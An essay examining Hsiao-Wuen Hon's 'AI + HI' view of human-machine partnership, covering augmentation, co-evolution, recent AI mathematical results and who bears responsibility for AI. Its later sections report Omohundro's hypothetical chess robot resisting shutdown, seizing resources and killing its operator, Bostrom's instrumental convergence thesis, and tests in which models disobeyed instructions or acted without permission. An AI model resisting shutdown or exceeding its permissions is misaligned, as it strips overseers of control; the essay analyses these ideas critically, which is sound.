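# Hsiao-Wuen Hon on combining human and artificial intelligence ("AI + HI")

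## Who Hsiao-Wuen Hon is and what he means by "AI + HI"

Hsiao-Wuen Hon (洪小文) is a computer scientist known for his work in speech recognition. He ran Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing, from 2007 to 2021. Since about 2016 he has argued in talks and interviews for combining artificial intelligence (AI) with human intelligence (HI), which he writes as "AI + HI". In his view, computers do the calculating and search through the data, people supply the ideas and judgment, and the two together do better than either would alone. Many technology executives believe something similar, but Hon's version is more specific than most because he has said which abilities belong to AI and which to HI, and has a theory of how progress in one changes the other.

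### From Carnegie Mellon to Beijing

Hon first used a computer in college, in 1981. By then he had long imagined a service that could answer any question, he told the Singapore writer Koh Buck Song in an interview for Microsoft's *Asia Vision Series*. He studied electrical engineering at National Taiwan University and then took a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University under Raj Reddy. Reddy, who later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had been a student of John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. Hon's doctoral years fell in an "AI winter" from 1986 to 1992, when governments, universities and companies slowed or stopped funding the field. On a Microsoft Research (2018) podcast, he counted two such winters in his career and said some researchers feared that hype would bring on another.

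After Carnegie Mellon, Hon led the development of a Chinese dictation product at Apple. In 1995 he joined Microsoft Research, which then had fewer than forty people. According to the speaker's biography for his 2016 conference talk, *Co-Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence*, he became deputy head of the Beijing laboratory in 2004, its head in 2007, and chairman of Microsoft's Asia-Pacific research and development group in 2014. He also led the region's work on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and co-wrote the graduate textbook *Spoken Language Processing*. Lidong Zhou took over the laboratory in July 2021, and Microsoft announced at the time that Hon would remain regional chairman.

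Sources disagree about when Hon left Microsoft. He has been on the board of Ambarella, an American chip designer, since August 2017, and Ambarella describes him each year in its proxy statement, the document a listed company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. In 2024 Ambarella still listed him as a current corporate vice president of Microsoft. Ambarella (2025) said he retired in 2023, but Ambarella's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the year as 2024. The later year is more likely because it fits two of the three statements, although the 2024 statement may have repeated the previous year's biography without updating it.

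According to his Microsoft profile, he is now a visiting professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and sits on the boards of Ambarella and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Both companies design chips for AI products, so he still has a professional interest in AI's success.

### What he has said, and when

Hon has presented "AI + HI" in talks, interviews and abstracts, but never at book length. His wording varies from one to the next.

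- October 2015: Allison Linn, in *At Microsoft Research Asia, artificial intelligence is informing, and informed by, the human experience*, a post on the company's research blog, reported Hon's view that AI can augment human tasks and experiences, with the chatbot Xiaoice as the example. The occasion was Microsoft Research's *Computing in the 21st Century 2015* (2015), a conference in Beijing.
- March 2016: days after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Hon argued in a television debate that people keep an unshakable lead over machines in creativity. The account is in a Chinese-language briefing, Boao Forum for Asia's *机器人与人工智能* (2016) ("Robots and artificial intelligence").
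- April, probably 2016: Hon told students at Tsinghua University in Beijing that AI might one day take the name "augmented intelligence". The source is Tsinghua University's *微软全球资深副总裁洪小文博士做客清华*, a report of his visit.
- About 2016: in the *Asia Vision* interview, which carries no date but mentions Microsoft products new in that year, he gave the sum AI + HI.
- November 2016: he gave the co-evolution talk in Seoul, at Microsoft Research's *Computing in the 21st Century 2016* (2016).
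- November 2017: Huang and Hwang, in *AI can be integrated with human intelligence to solve problems*, a news item for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reported his view that the two can combine into a "super intelligence".
- December 2017: he spoke on co-evolution again at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), this time with a ranking of the kinds of intelligence. The account is HKUST's *Microsoft’s talk on “Co-Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence”* (2017).
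- November 2018: the podcast, his fullest explanation in his own words.
- About 2019: an undated Microsoft feature on the "art of augmentation".
- July 2026: Hon's *AI+HI* (2026), a lecture announced for 16 July at National Taiwan University, where he had been an undergraduate.

Microsoft published most of this record while it employed Hon and sold some of the products he was describing. The questions are friendly, and hardly anyone challenges him. Most of the rest comes from universities that had invited him and had no reason to challenge him either. The only source for the 2026 lecture is its abstract, which outlines what he planned to argue. The record also has a gap from about 2019 to 2026, when chatbots built on large language models came into general use, so readers can compare his views before and after but can see little of how any change happened.

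### Two halves of a brain, then a ladder

In the *Asia Vision* interview, Hon compared the partnership to a brain, with computers as "the best-ever left brain", for logic and rationality, and people as "the best-ever right brain", for creativity, judgment and wisdom. Together they form intelligence, or augmented intelligence. He pointed out that nobody would race a machine to work out the square root of 2. In his view, people should leave data crunching to computers and concentrate on insight.

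The comparison is loose, since logic and creativity are not split so neatly between the hemispheres of a real brain. Hon's argument does not depend on such a split. He uses the comparison to divide labour between AI and humans by kind of ability. But it also implies that the division is permanent, because the left half of a brain never grows into a right half, and Hon does not argue for that.

In Hong Kong, Hon presented a ranking he called the Intelligence Hierarchy. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are computation and memory, perception (recognising a face or a spoken word), cognition, creativity and wisdom. HKUST reported that he went through it step by step, explaining how AI differed from people and what it could do. In this ranking, the boundary between machine and person can move as machines reach higher levels. The abstract of his July 2026 lecture describes such a shift. AI takes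 on "more computation, perception, and cognition", the lower levels in their original order, while judgment, taste, responsibility, context and wisdom become more valuable. He singled out the "changing division of labor" between the two intelligences as the most important change.

In 2016, "AI + HI" described a fixed division of work between machines and people, but in 2026 it describes one that shifts as machines improve. The newer version fits events better but is less reassuring, because on tasks where the machine can also do the person's share, the person adds nothing.

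A person can help a machine without being better than it at anything, just as a second doctor can catch a more skilled colleague's mistake. But this works only if the two make different mistakes and somebody can tell which answer to trust. Hon does not discuss this case and relies on the simpler condition that people stay ahead on the upper rungs.

The "super intelligence" in the report by Huang and Hwang refers to this combined performance of people and machines. So does "Human+Machine=Superman", the slogan with which Hon closed his Tsinghua lecture. Neither refers to superintelligence in its now usual sense, a machine that outperforms people by itself.

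### Augmentation and replacement

Augmentation means using a machine to extend what a person can do while the person still takes part in the task, whereas replacement means the machine does the whole task without a person.

The first idea long predates Hon's use of it. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart published a programme for "augmenting human intellect". Licklider accepted that in the distant future machines might do most of the thinking alone, after a long and productive partnership with people. Hon, at least in Koh's account of the interview, expected people always to be smarter than their machines.

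One of Hon's examples is Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that lets a blind person take a picture and hear a description of who is in it, their rough age, their expression and what they are doing. This is a clear case of augmentation. Another example is elevator repair. Hon said technicians had to make several trips to download data from a broken elevator before they could fix it, whereas connected sensors could report continuously on which parts were wearing out. The sensors replace the data-gathering trips, but they augment the technician, who still does the repair. Whether AI counts as replacing or augmenting people depends on how broadly one defines the task. Hon prefers a definition broad enough to include the final decision. "The highest value of AI is to help people and organizations make better decisions," he told Microsoft.

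Whether a machine augments people also depends on whose task it is. Hon wants people to feel about AI as they feel about tractors, cars and airplanes, which are stronger or faster than people but which nobody resents. A tractor augments the farmer who drives it, but it also lets that farmer do the work of many farmhands, who might say it replaced them.

AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with tools, are even harder to fit under the definition. Suppose a person gives an agent a goal in the morning and reads the result in the evening. The person still has a part in the task, as long as choosing the goal and checking the outcome count as parts of it and the person really does check. If they accept the result without checking it, the agent has in practice replaced them, even if the arrangement is called augmentation.

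The contrast "augment, not replace" came from people other than Hon. In the 2015 post, it is Linn's paraphrase. On the podcast, the host, Gretchen Huizinga, offered the phrase, and Hon responded with a different point, that machines have no life of their own. The Tsinghua report attributes the term "augmented intelligence" to him, which describes what AI can add but not what it will leave to people.

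### Co-evolution

Hon's other main idea, which he calls co-evolution, is that progress in AI also changes how people understand and use their own intelligence. In the abstract of the 2016 talk, he added little to the title. He wrote that AI belongs to a long line of tools that helped civilizations grow, and that people need a sound understanding of what it can and cannot do. He makes the argument for co-evolution in the podcast.

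Hon's idea starts from a view of intelligence that, he told Huizinga in 2018, he would not have held ten years earlier. People used to think of an intelligent person as someone who could memorize a great deal or compute quickly and accurately. Now no one tries to compete with a calculator, let alone a computer, and people rely on machines for memory too. Hon joked that he still did not know his home phone number three years after moving. Handing such work to machines frees people to take on harder problems and to come up with algorithms that let computers help with those too. The process is mutual because people improve the machines, which in turn change what people spend their time thinking about.

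Hon's view probably changed because of progress in his own field, as computers began to recognise speech and pictures and fewer things remained that only people could do. He says each advance in AI taught him something about his own intelligence. Pocket calculators alone cannot explain the change, since they were everywhere by the 1980s, long before the decade in which he says it happened.

Hon is making two claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that people stop treating a skill as a mark of intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with arithmetic. The second is that people freed from routine mental work go on to do harder mental work. The forgotten phone number supports the first claim, but it doesn't show what Hon did with the attention he saved. His Hong Kong talk came closer to supporting the second, since he also described research on using machines to help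 people learn.

AI researchers call the first claim the "AI effect", and they usually complain that once a program can do something, people decide it never required intelligence. Hon welcomes the same observation because he sees it as a way for people to find out what they are best at. But it can make his position impossible to refute. If people redefine human intelligence every time a machine catches up, machines will always lack what is distinctively human, however capable they become. AI + HI can be tested only if somebody names the human abilities in advance and doesn't change the list later. Hon named them in 2016 and again in 2026, and the two lists differ.

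## Creativity, judgment and wisdom: what Hon says people do best

Hon expects people to stay ahead in creativity, judgment and wisdom because he thinks people and machines get their ideas in different ways. Between 2017 and about 2019 he gave four reasons for this, though never all in one place. He said that AI learns from huge amounts of data while people create from very little, that AI can answer "what" but not "why", that the algorithms come from people, and that a machine with general intelligence is a long way off. He gave all four reasons before chatbots built on large language models came into general use, and some have held up better than others.

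### The argument from small data

Hon's example of small data, on the 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, was Albert Einstein. Einstein had no equipment to observe what he was theorising about, Hon said, and a hundred years later physicists with modern instruments could "barely observe those waves". Hon seems to have meant gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916 and that detectors first picked up in 2015. Einstein, he said, had no big data and probably "zero data". Hon thinks ordinary invention works much the same way. People look at a little data for inspiration, then come up with an idea and can't explain where it came from. AI needs many examples, though it can search through far more of them than a person could.

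Einstein had more than zero data. He knew that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, and that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 he used that discrepancy to check general relativity. He had also spent years learning other people's physics first. But "small" is fair, and Hon is right that people learn from much less data than machines do. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that goes into a language model. Hon's conclusion, however, depends on conflating learning with inventing. A system that needed a great deal of data to learn might still produce an idea that was nowhere in the data.

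Einstein is also an odd choice to represent people in general. Dawei Wang of the University of Hong Kong's business school and his collaborators compared people with AI models on creativity and found nearly identical average scores, according to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026). As a group, people still had an advantage because they differed more from one another. This supports Hon's case, but a company that pairs one employee with one AI system would get little of that advantage.

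His second premise is that most AI is a black box, a system whose answers people can use although nobody can say why it gave them. He told Huizinga that it could solve "the what problem" but not "the why problem", on which he thought researchers had made no significant progress. Knowing "what" can still be useful without knowing "why". In the *Asia Vision* interview, for example, he expected correlations in data on patients' genes and habits to lead to personalised treatment. Such a correlation can point a doctor to the right drug without showing why the drug works.

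But Hon treats it as normal for creative people not to know where their ideas come from, so on his own account people are partly black boxes too. He can hardly count this against machines. People can often give reasons for an idea once they have it, and a fair comparison would be of how well people and machines do that.

On the podcast he also said that the algorithms "always come from us". In the *Asia Vision* interview he had compared a machine that nobody programs to "a dead horse". He was more careful in Microsoft's *The art of augmentation*, about 2019, saying that someone might one day work out how AI could write its own algorithms, "but right now, I don't see that happening". He doubted that science would come close to a machine that could think for itself without human input, because he thought this would mean replicating human consciousness.

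Hon's last premise, reported in Asian Scientist's *The AI Spring Is Coming* (2017), is that it will be "a long time before AI can catch up" with people's general intelligence, by which he meant that they know a bit of everything and can create some things. He said AI had produced many "expert systems", his term for machines that do one thing very well. He included AlphaGo and even cars and airplanes. Researchers were trying to build a system that could recognise objects and also listen, learn and create.

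### An algorithm no person wrote

In October 2026 AI models found a new algorithm, or step-by-step method, for 3-SAT, a problem that computer scientists had studied for half a century. The problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition specifies values for at most three variables and holds if at least one of them has its specified value. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all.

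Methods faster than trying every possibility already existed. But in 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ time. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook described in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) as the claim that the worst case takes exponential time. Researchers derived hundreds of other results from it.

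Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. An internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. A model at OpenAI reached a similar result independently. The running time is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

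The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so whatever constant $\varepsilon$ one picks, the algorithm beats $2^{\varepsilon n}$ once $n$ is large enough.

The advance is narrow. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) accept that the hypothesis is false but show that many results derived from it still hold, in slightly weaker form, under a 1990 conjecture that the new algorithms do not refute. The algorithm also won't be used soon. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, a number with some 1,800 digits. Even so, a machine came up with the idea, and Hon's premise was about who has the idea.

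Hon could credit the algorithm to the people who built Claude, but by that standard Einstein's teachers would get credit for general relativity. A better defence is that he was describing the AI of his time, and in 2019 he did say "maybe one day". That defends his 2019 forecast, but not the "always" he used in 2018. The link he drew between independent thought and consciousness also looks wrong, or at least unnecessary, because whether or not Claude is conscious, nobody had to work out how to replicate consciousness before it could find the algorithm.

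The result is also relevant to his first two premises. Claude had learned from a vast amount of text, but none of it contained an algorithm that solved 3-SAT this fast, because nobody had found one. Claude drew on earlier work (the paper has 92 references), much as Einstein did.

The paper includes a proof that the algorithm works, and Anthropic has also written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof is about as good an answer to "why is this true?" as anyone can give. Why Claude hit on the idea is a separate question, and perhaps no easier to answer than it would be for a human mathematician. Hon's worry still applies in another form, because the paper gives all the reasons but people have followed only some of them. The website that hosts the paper labels its text as primarily AI-generated and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts".

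Two results on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, look more like the partnership Hon has in mind. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a partial result, a new lower bound. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. Sumner's ambition and persistence were real contributions, but not the kind Hon had in mind when he spoke of creativity.

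The full proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). This is the best example yet of AI + HI, and it involves the most famous of these problems. Alpöge used his expert judgment to choose a direction, and Claude went further along it than he could. The example is also awkward for Hon, because he had reserved creative work for people, and Claude's share included the creative work near the end.

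### Judgment when nobody can check the answer

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Claude could try 650 bad ideas in August because testing an idea took little effort, and a system that can do this can make up for weak judgment by trying more ideas. A manager deciding which of two projects to fund can't, because the project will take a year and nobody will ever learn how the other one would have gone. If people keep an advantage in judgment, it should show up in choices like this.

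Baig, Joren and Benton tested such a choice in *TASTE* (August 2026). They asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026. Two of them scored near chance, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

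This is the 2026 evidence most favourable to Hon. In the same autumn that AI settled famous problems in mathematics, it was nearly useless at telling a good research proposal from a worse one. A researcher who could match the experts 77% of the time would usually gain little from a colleague who matched them 60% of the time.

This is still one small test, with only 92 pairs. A score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the best model may have been barely better than chance. For the same reason, a score slightly below chance means little. The gap to the human figure is harder to attribute to sample size, but that figure is an estimate, and it implies that people disagree with the experts' verdict nearly a quarter of the time. The labels also record what experts prefer. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which were better, and a model with good but unfashionable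 judgment would score badly.

Hon's claim that people judge better than machines covers judgment in general, but the test supports it only for choosing between safety proposals at the end of 2026. That is a specialist's task in a young field where even specialists disagree. A doctor deciding whether to operate or a judge passing sentence relies on different knowledge and gets different feedback.

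### Xiaoice and the appearance of caring

In *The art of augmentation*, Hon doubted that anyone would ever artificially replicate emotions, imagination or creativity. By then his own laboratory had produced one of the most successful attempts to imitate emotions, a chatbot called Xiaoice ("Little Bing"). Microsoft offered it on Chinese social platforms and, under the name Rinna, in Japan. Its developers mined real conversations on social networks to teach it how people talk, then improved it with data from its own users. Hon thought that older chatbots, such as ELIZA from the 1960s, had failed because they never left the laboratory.

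Hon told Asian Scientist that Xiaoice had more than 40 million users in China and Japan by the start of 2017. An average session ran to more than 20 exchanges, which he compared with two or three, and never more than five, when people message friends and family. Hon reasoned that people's time is valuable, so they would not chat for 20 turns with something that had nothing interesting to say. Koh wrote in the Microsoft interview that a quarter of users had reportedly told Xiaoice "I love you".

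The numbers show that people wanted to keep talking, but they are weaker evidence of emotional connection than they seem. Friends can send each other two messages at lunch and resume the conversation in the evening, because they expect to go on talking for years. Xiaoice answered at once and never had to leave the conversation. A long session may also mean only that the user was lonely.

Hon better explained what Xiaoice did for people when he described thank-you notes from its users. People who posted about a subject they cared about felt ignored when nobody replied. Xiaoice replied to every post, and users wrote that they now felt "cared for" and that their opinions mattered. Hon added that everyone knew Xiaoice was not human.

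In Hon's view, nobody was caring for Xiaoice's users. He said on the podcast that a machine has no life, and something with no life has nothing at stake in how a user's day went. A friend who cares will worry about you when you aren't there, and will sometimes tell you what you don't want to hear, even if it strains the friendship. Xiaoice gave users sympathetic replies but did neither of these things. So seeming to care is different from caring, even if no one could tell the difference from a single message.

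Whether the difference matters to the division of tasks depends on what the person wanted. If they wanted a response to a post about hiking, a good reply from Xiaoice did the whole job. That makes it a case of replacement as defined earlier, although Linn reported it as augmentation. It may not have displaced anyone, since the complaint was that no human was replying. If they wanted someone to care what happened to them, no reply could be enough by itself, because the words were only evidence that someone cared.

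Hon made a similar distinction, saying that Xiaoice was for contact with strangers who share an interest and was not meant to address connection with close friends and family. The distinction is sensible, but the users who typed "I love you" may not have kept to it. A person can know that a chatbot isn't human and still come to rely on it as if it were.

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Beijing laboratory that Hon later ran, puts more weight on emotion than Hon does. In Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), Lee expects AI to win in every field that involves data, and human value to lie increasingly in intuition, emotional connection and dealing with other people. Hon names none of these in his latest list. The two men had similar careers and saw the same technology arrive, so the difference suggests that neither has a rule for deciding which abilities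 to count as human strengths.

### From creativity to taste

Hon's own lists have changed as well.

| Occasion | What people contribute | What machines contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with Microsoft, about 2016 | Creativity, judgment, wisdom | Logic, rationality, data crunching |
| Microsoft Research podcast, 2018 | Creativity, problem solving, wisdom, the algorithms | Calculation, memory, searching through data |
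| Feature by Microsoft, about 2019 | Imagination, creativity, emotions | Repetitive work, sifting data |
| Abstract by Hon, 2026 | Judgment, taste, responsibility, context, wisdom | Computation, perception, cognition |

Hon's 2026 abstract does not list creativity among human strengths, though it does not attribute it to machines either. In 2016 he had put creativity first, both in the interview and in the abstract of his co-evolution talk, where he wrote that people can excel in "creativity and judgment". The omission may mean little, because the 2026 abstract is short and addresses business leaders. But its first sentence describes AI as having been "a tool for generating content", and after writing that, Hon may have found it hard to claim creativity for people alone. He lists taste instead, which changes the human role in his partnership from making things to choosing among things that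 other people or machines have made.

His fourth premise, stated in 2017, was that general intelligence was a long time off, and it has also weakened. In 2026 he calls AI "a general-purpose engine for cognitive work" that increasingly plans, acts, uses tools and learns through feedback. He wasn't strictly wrong, since he gave no date, but most readers would have taken "a long time" to mean more than nine years.

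The new list is harder to test than the old one. Responsibility is more a position somebody holds than a skill. Context is often information, such as knowing that a client is about to go bankrupt, and a company can give an AI system access to much of that. Hon has declined to define wisdom. "I don't think I'm qualified," he said on the podcast, before suggesting that it has to do with giving good advice. Most people would call the remaining two, judgment and taste, forms of cognition, which Hon assigns to the machine.

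One could object that what Hon says people do best is only what machines can't do yet. This is the AI effect again. Peake's *Has AI Changed the Meaning of Intelligence?* quotes John McCarthy's complaint about it: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

Hon can defend the changes to his list by pointing to co-evolution. If that idea is right, the line between what people and AI do best should move, and a list unchanged since 2016 would count against him. The defense is fair, though only up to a point, because scientists should revise their views when the facts change.

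But the reply can't cover everything he said. In 2016 he called the human lead in creativity unshakable, and in 2018 he said the algorithms "always" come from people. Both were claims that the line between what people and machines do best would not move, and he made the second in the same interview in which he explained co-evolution. The reply also removes most of the comfort in the original message. A student choosing a career from Hon's 2026 list has no assurance that taste will last any longer than creativity, which a student would have relied on in 2016.

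Some work might also stay with humans because people want a person to do it, even where a machine would do it better. A system could beat every doctor at diagnosis, and a patient might still want to hear the result from a doctor. If Hon rested his case on examples like that, progress in AI would weaken it much less, but he would then be describing what people want from one another rather than what they do best.

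## Responsibility and values: why Hon says people stay in charge

Hon lists responsibility among human strengths in his 2026 abstract, but he had argued years earlier that people are in charge of AI and are responsible for whatever it does. His reason was that people made machines and machines are not alive, so the argument doesn't depend on people being better than machines at anything.

### From a dead horse to "regulate the human"

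Hon made part of the argument in the *Asia Vision* interview of about 2016 and part on the Microsoft Research podcast in 2018. Together, the parts form four steps.

1. A machine does only what people program it to do. The "dead horse" comparison comes from Microsoft's *When AI meets HI*, the second part of the interview, where Hon adds that a machine nobody programs "can't do anything".
2. A machine has no life and no genes. Genes push people to survive, love their children and compete for resources, and Hon sees nothing in a machine that does the same.
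3. When a machine does harm, the harm therefore traces back to a person. Hon accepts that there are bad machines, but he told Huizinga that behind them is "a bad human designer".
4. The law should therefore regulate people, and nobody needs to worry about the machine.

Hon calls people the "master" in this relationship. He said on the podcast that it is "very clear" who the master is, because people invented the machines and supply the algorithms. He saw no moral problem with the word, because machines "are not a real lifeform".

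Being alive seems the wrong test for that. A houseplant is alive and has DNA, but people don't object to owning one. They object to cruelty to a dog because a dog can suffer. "Master" can also mean either someone who makes a thing or someone who controls it, and Hon's evidence is only about making.

Huizinga suggested a variation in which somebody designs a machine for a good purpose and somebody else takes it over with bad intentions. "But still people," Hon replied. He was right about that case, but both versions involve someone who means harm. Neither he nor Huizinga brought up harm that nobody intends, as in most accidents with machines.

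Hon read Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics the same way. According to Koh, he thought people had misunderstood them, because all laws apply to humans and aim to regulate how humans behave towards machines. The text of the laws does not support this reading. Wikipedia's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2007) quotes them from a 1942 story, and they require a robot not to injure people, to obey orders unless that would injure someone, and to protect itself unless that would break either of the other two laws.

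Hon's point works better when applied to real law. A robot can follow a rule only if somebody builds it to, so a law about robots is in practice a law about their makers. But a maker required to sell robots that don't injure people still has to find out what the robots will do. Car-safety law similarly binds manufacturers, but much of it is about the cars themselves, including their brakes.

### What "programmed" means for a trained model

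In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that the computer follows. Developers of current AI models instead collect a huge amount of text, decide which kinds of answer to reward, and write a training program. That program gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model's output comes closer to what the developers want. The developers don't write out each behaviour, and they often can't tell from the numbers why the model did one thing and not another.

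Hon knew well that machines learn from data. Speech recognisers were already learning from recordings when he was a doctoral student. Elsewhere in the interview, Microsoft describes data as a big part of how machines learn. Xiaoice also learned from data, and nobody could have written all its replies by hand.

So he probably meant "programmed" loosely, in the sense that no machine starts or learns anything until people set it up. That is true, but it doesn't show that there is a bad human behind every bad machine. For that, somebody must have chosen the harmful behaviour, and even ordinary software has bugs that nobody chose. A trained model doesn't even have a faulty line that a programmer could hope to find and correct, as ordinary software does.

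Developers have reported models acting against instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) found that models from several companies sometimes disobeyed direct instructions in simulated tests, and the company's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says the model was sometimes too ready to act without permission when operating a computer. Tests designed to find such behavior are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use, but a few cases are enough to count against Hon's claim, which was about what machines can do at all.

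### Survival without a survival instinct

Hon is right that machines have no genes driving them to survive. Animals that avoided death left more descendants than animals that didn't, and no AI model has that history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work is a standard source for worries about AI, agrees with him this far. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an artificial mind could be less like a person than a space alien, because the alien would have evolved. The artificial mind need not care about food, injury or offspring for their own sake.

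Bostrom draws a different conclusion from Hon, arguing that a system that doesn't care about surviving can still have a reason to survive if it has a goal it can't reach after being switched off.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made this argument earlier. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still cause harm. His best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) works through the example in detail. The robot can infer that it will win no games while unplugged, so preventing anyone from unplugging it helps it win. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, killing the roboticist would also serve its goal, which includes no rule against murder.

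The robot would seek resources for the same reason. More computing power would improve its game, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The basic AI drives in one sentence*, states each of these as a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more resources.

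Bostrom's general version is the "instrumental convergence" thesis. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but they have good reason to do it, since not doing it would cause trouble with everything else they want.

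This directly answers Hon, who had said that machines have no gene that makes them fight for survival or resources. The robot fights for both, even though its only goal is chess.

But the argument applies only if the system, besides having a goal, understands that somebody could switch it off and can act to prevent that. An ordinary chess program chooses only among chess moves, so it never resists when its user closes the window. Nearly all AI in 2016 was like that, so Hon's reassurance was reasonable at the time, but it is less reasonable for the agents in his 2026 abstract.

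Critics have also attacked the assumption that the machine would be single-minded. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems research group, summarizes Omohundro's argument as the claim that for such systems the goals "will always justify the means". But finishing its work is not the only consideration for a model that has also learned to defer to people. Omohundro allows for this, since he describes his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", but someone then has to counteract them and check that it worked.

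In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and finds that rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. He doesn't find that it will probably act to promote its own survival or acquire resources, which seriously weakens the claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to do so. The result matters less for the systems companies build, because nobody picks their goals at random. Customers want agents that finish long tasks, which an agent can't do if someone turns it off.

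Hon's argument leaves out another possible route to the same behaviour. Language models learn from the writing of people, who do have genes. Their stories, letters and business advice are full of people trying to stay alive and get ahead. Bostrom expected that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives. A model trained on human text may pick up a weaker version of human motives, though how much is uncertain.

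### Consciousness, goals and control

Hon also saw no reason to build a conscious machine. He told Microsoft in about 2019 that when he was starting out in AI, he had worried about machines becoming smarter than people, and he remembered watching *Terminator 2*. He stopped worrying as he learned more about the technology. He linked independent thought to consciousness and said, "If something has consciousness, you cannot control it," and he thought nobody had a use for a machine that won't obey.

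He conflates being conscious, having a goal and being hard to control. A conscious thing has experiences, such as pain. A thing has a goal, in the sense that matters here, if it acts in ways that tend to bring about some result. It is hard to control if people can't reliably stop it or change what it does. Most people believe that dogs are conscious, yet many dogs obey commands. A chess program has the goal of winning but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't experience anything.

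A thing can also be hard to control without being conscious or having much of a goal. In 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Morris wanted to show how weak network security was, so he released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. Because he had misjudged the design, it copied itself far more often than he had planned and overwhelmed machines across the early internet. Morris and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

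Hon asks what the point would be of building a machine that goes out of control. Morris saw no point in it either, but it happened anyway. A company has an obvious commercial reason to build an agent that can work for hours without supervision, and any trouble controlling it would be a side effect.

An essay republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2017) makes the same distinction, arguing that the risks from artificial life forms "do not depend on their being conscious". Its author would rather live with conscious machines than with "thoughtless automatons", and thinks they might help people manage the dangers. The essay also suggests that somebody might build a conscious machine because people want machines that can introspect and so explain why they do what they do, and it treats introspection as one of the main ingredients of consciousness. Hon wants such explanations too, since one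 of his complaints about AI was that it couldn't answer "why". Whether introspection would amount to consciousness is a much harder question. But even if Hon is right that no machine will ever be conscious, that doesn't show whether people can control one.

### Blame without intent

Hon has a good reply to most of this. People can be responsible for what a machine does even when nobody intended it, and the law already works that way. A jury convicted Morris, and in 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to get into the computers without authorization but not that he meant to do damage. Manufacturers often have to pay for injuries caused by defects they never intended. The moral case is similar, because a company that releases a system it can't fully predict has chosen to risk other people's safety, and people can blame it for that choice.

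With this reply Hon can give up the "bad human designer" and keep his conclusion that everything is "attributed to people". That conclusion is worth keeping because it means a bank whose AI system wrongly refuses loans can't blame the software. But it doesn't settle which people are responsible. One company may have trained the model, another built it into a product, and a customer given it the instruction that led to the harm. Unless the law divides the responsibility among them, each can blame the other two.

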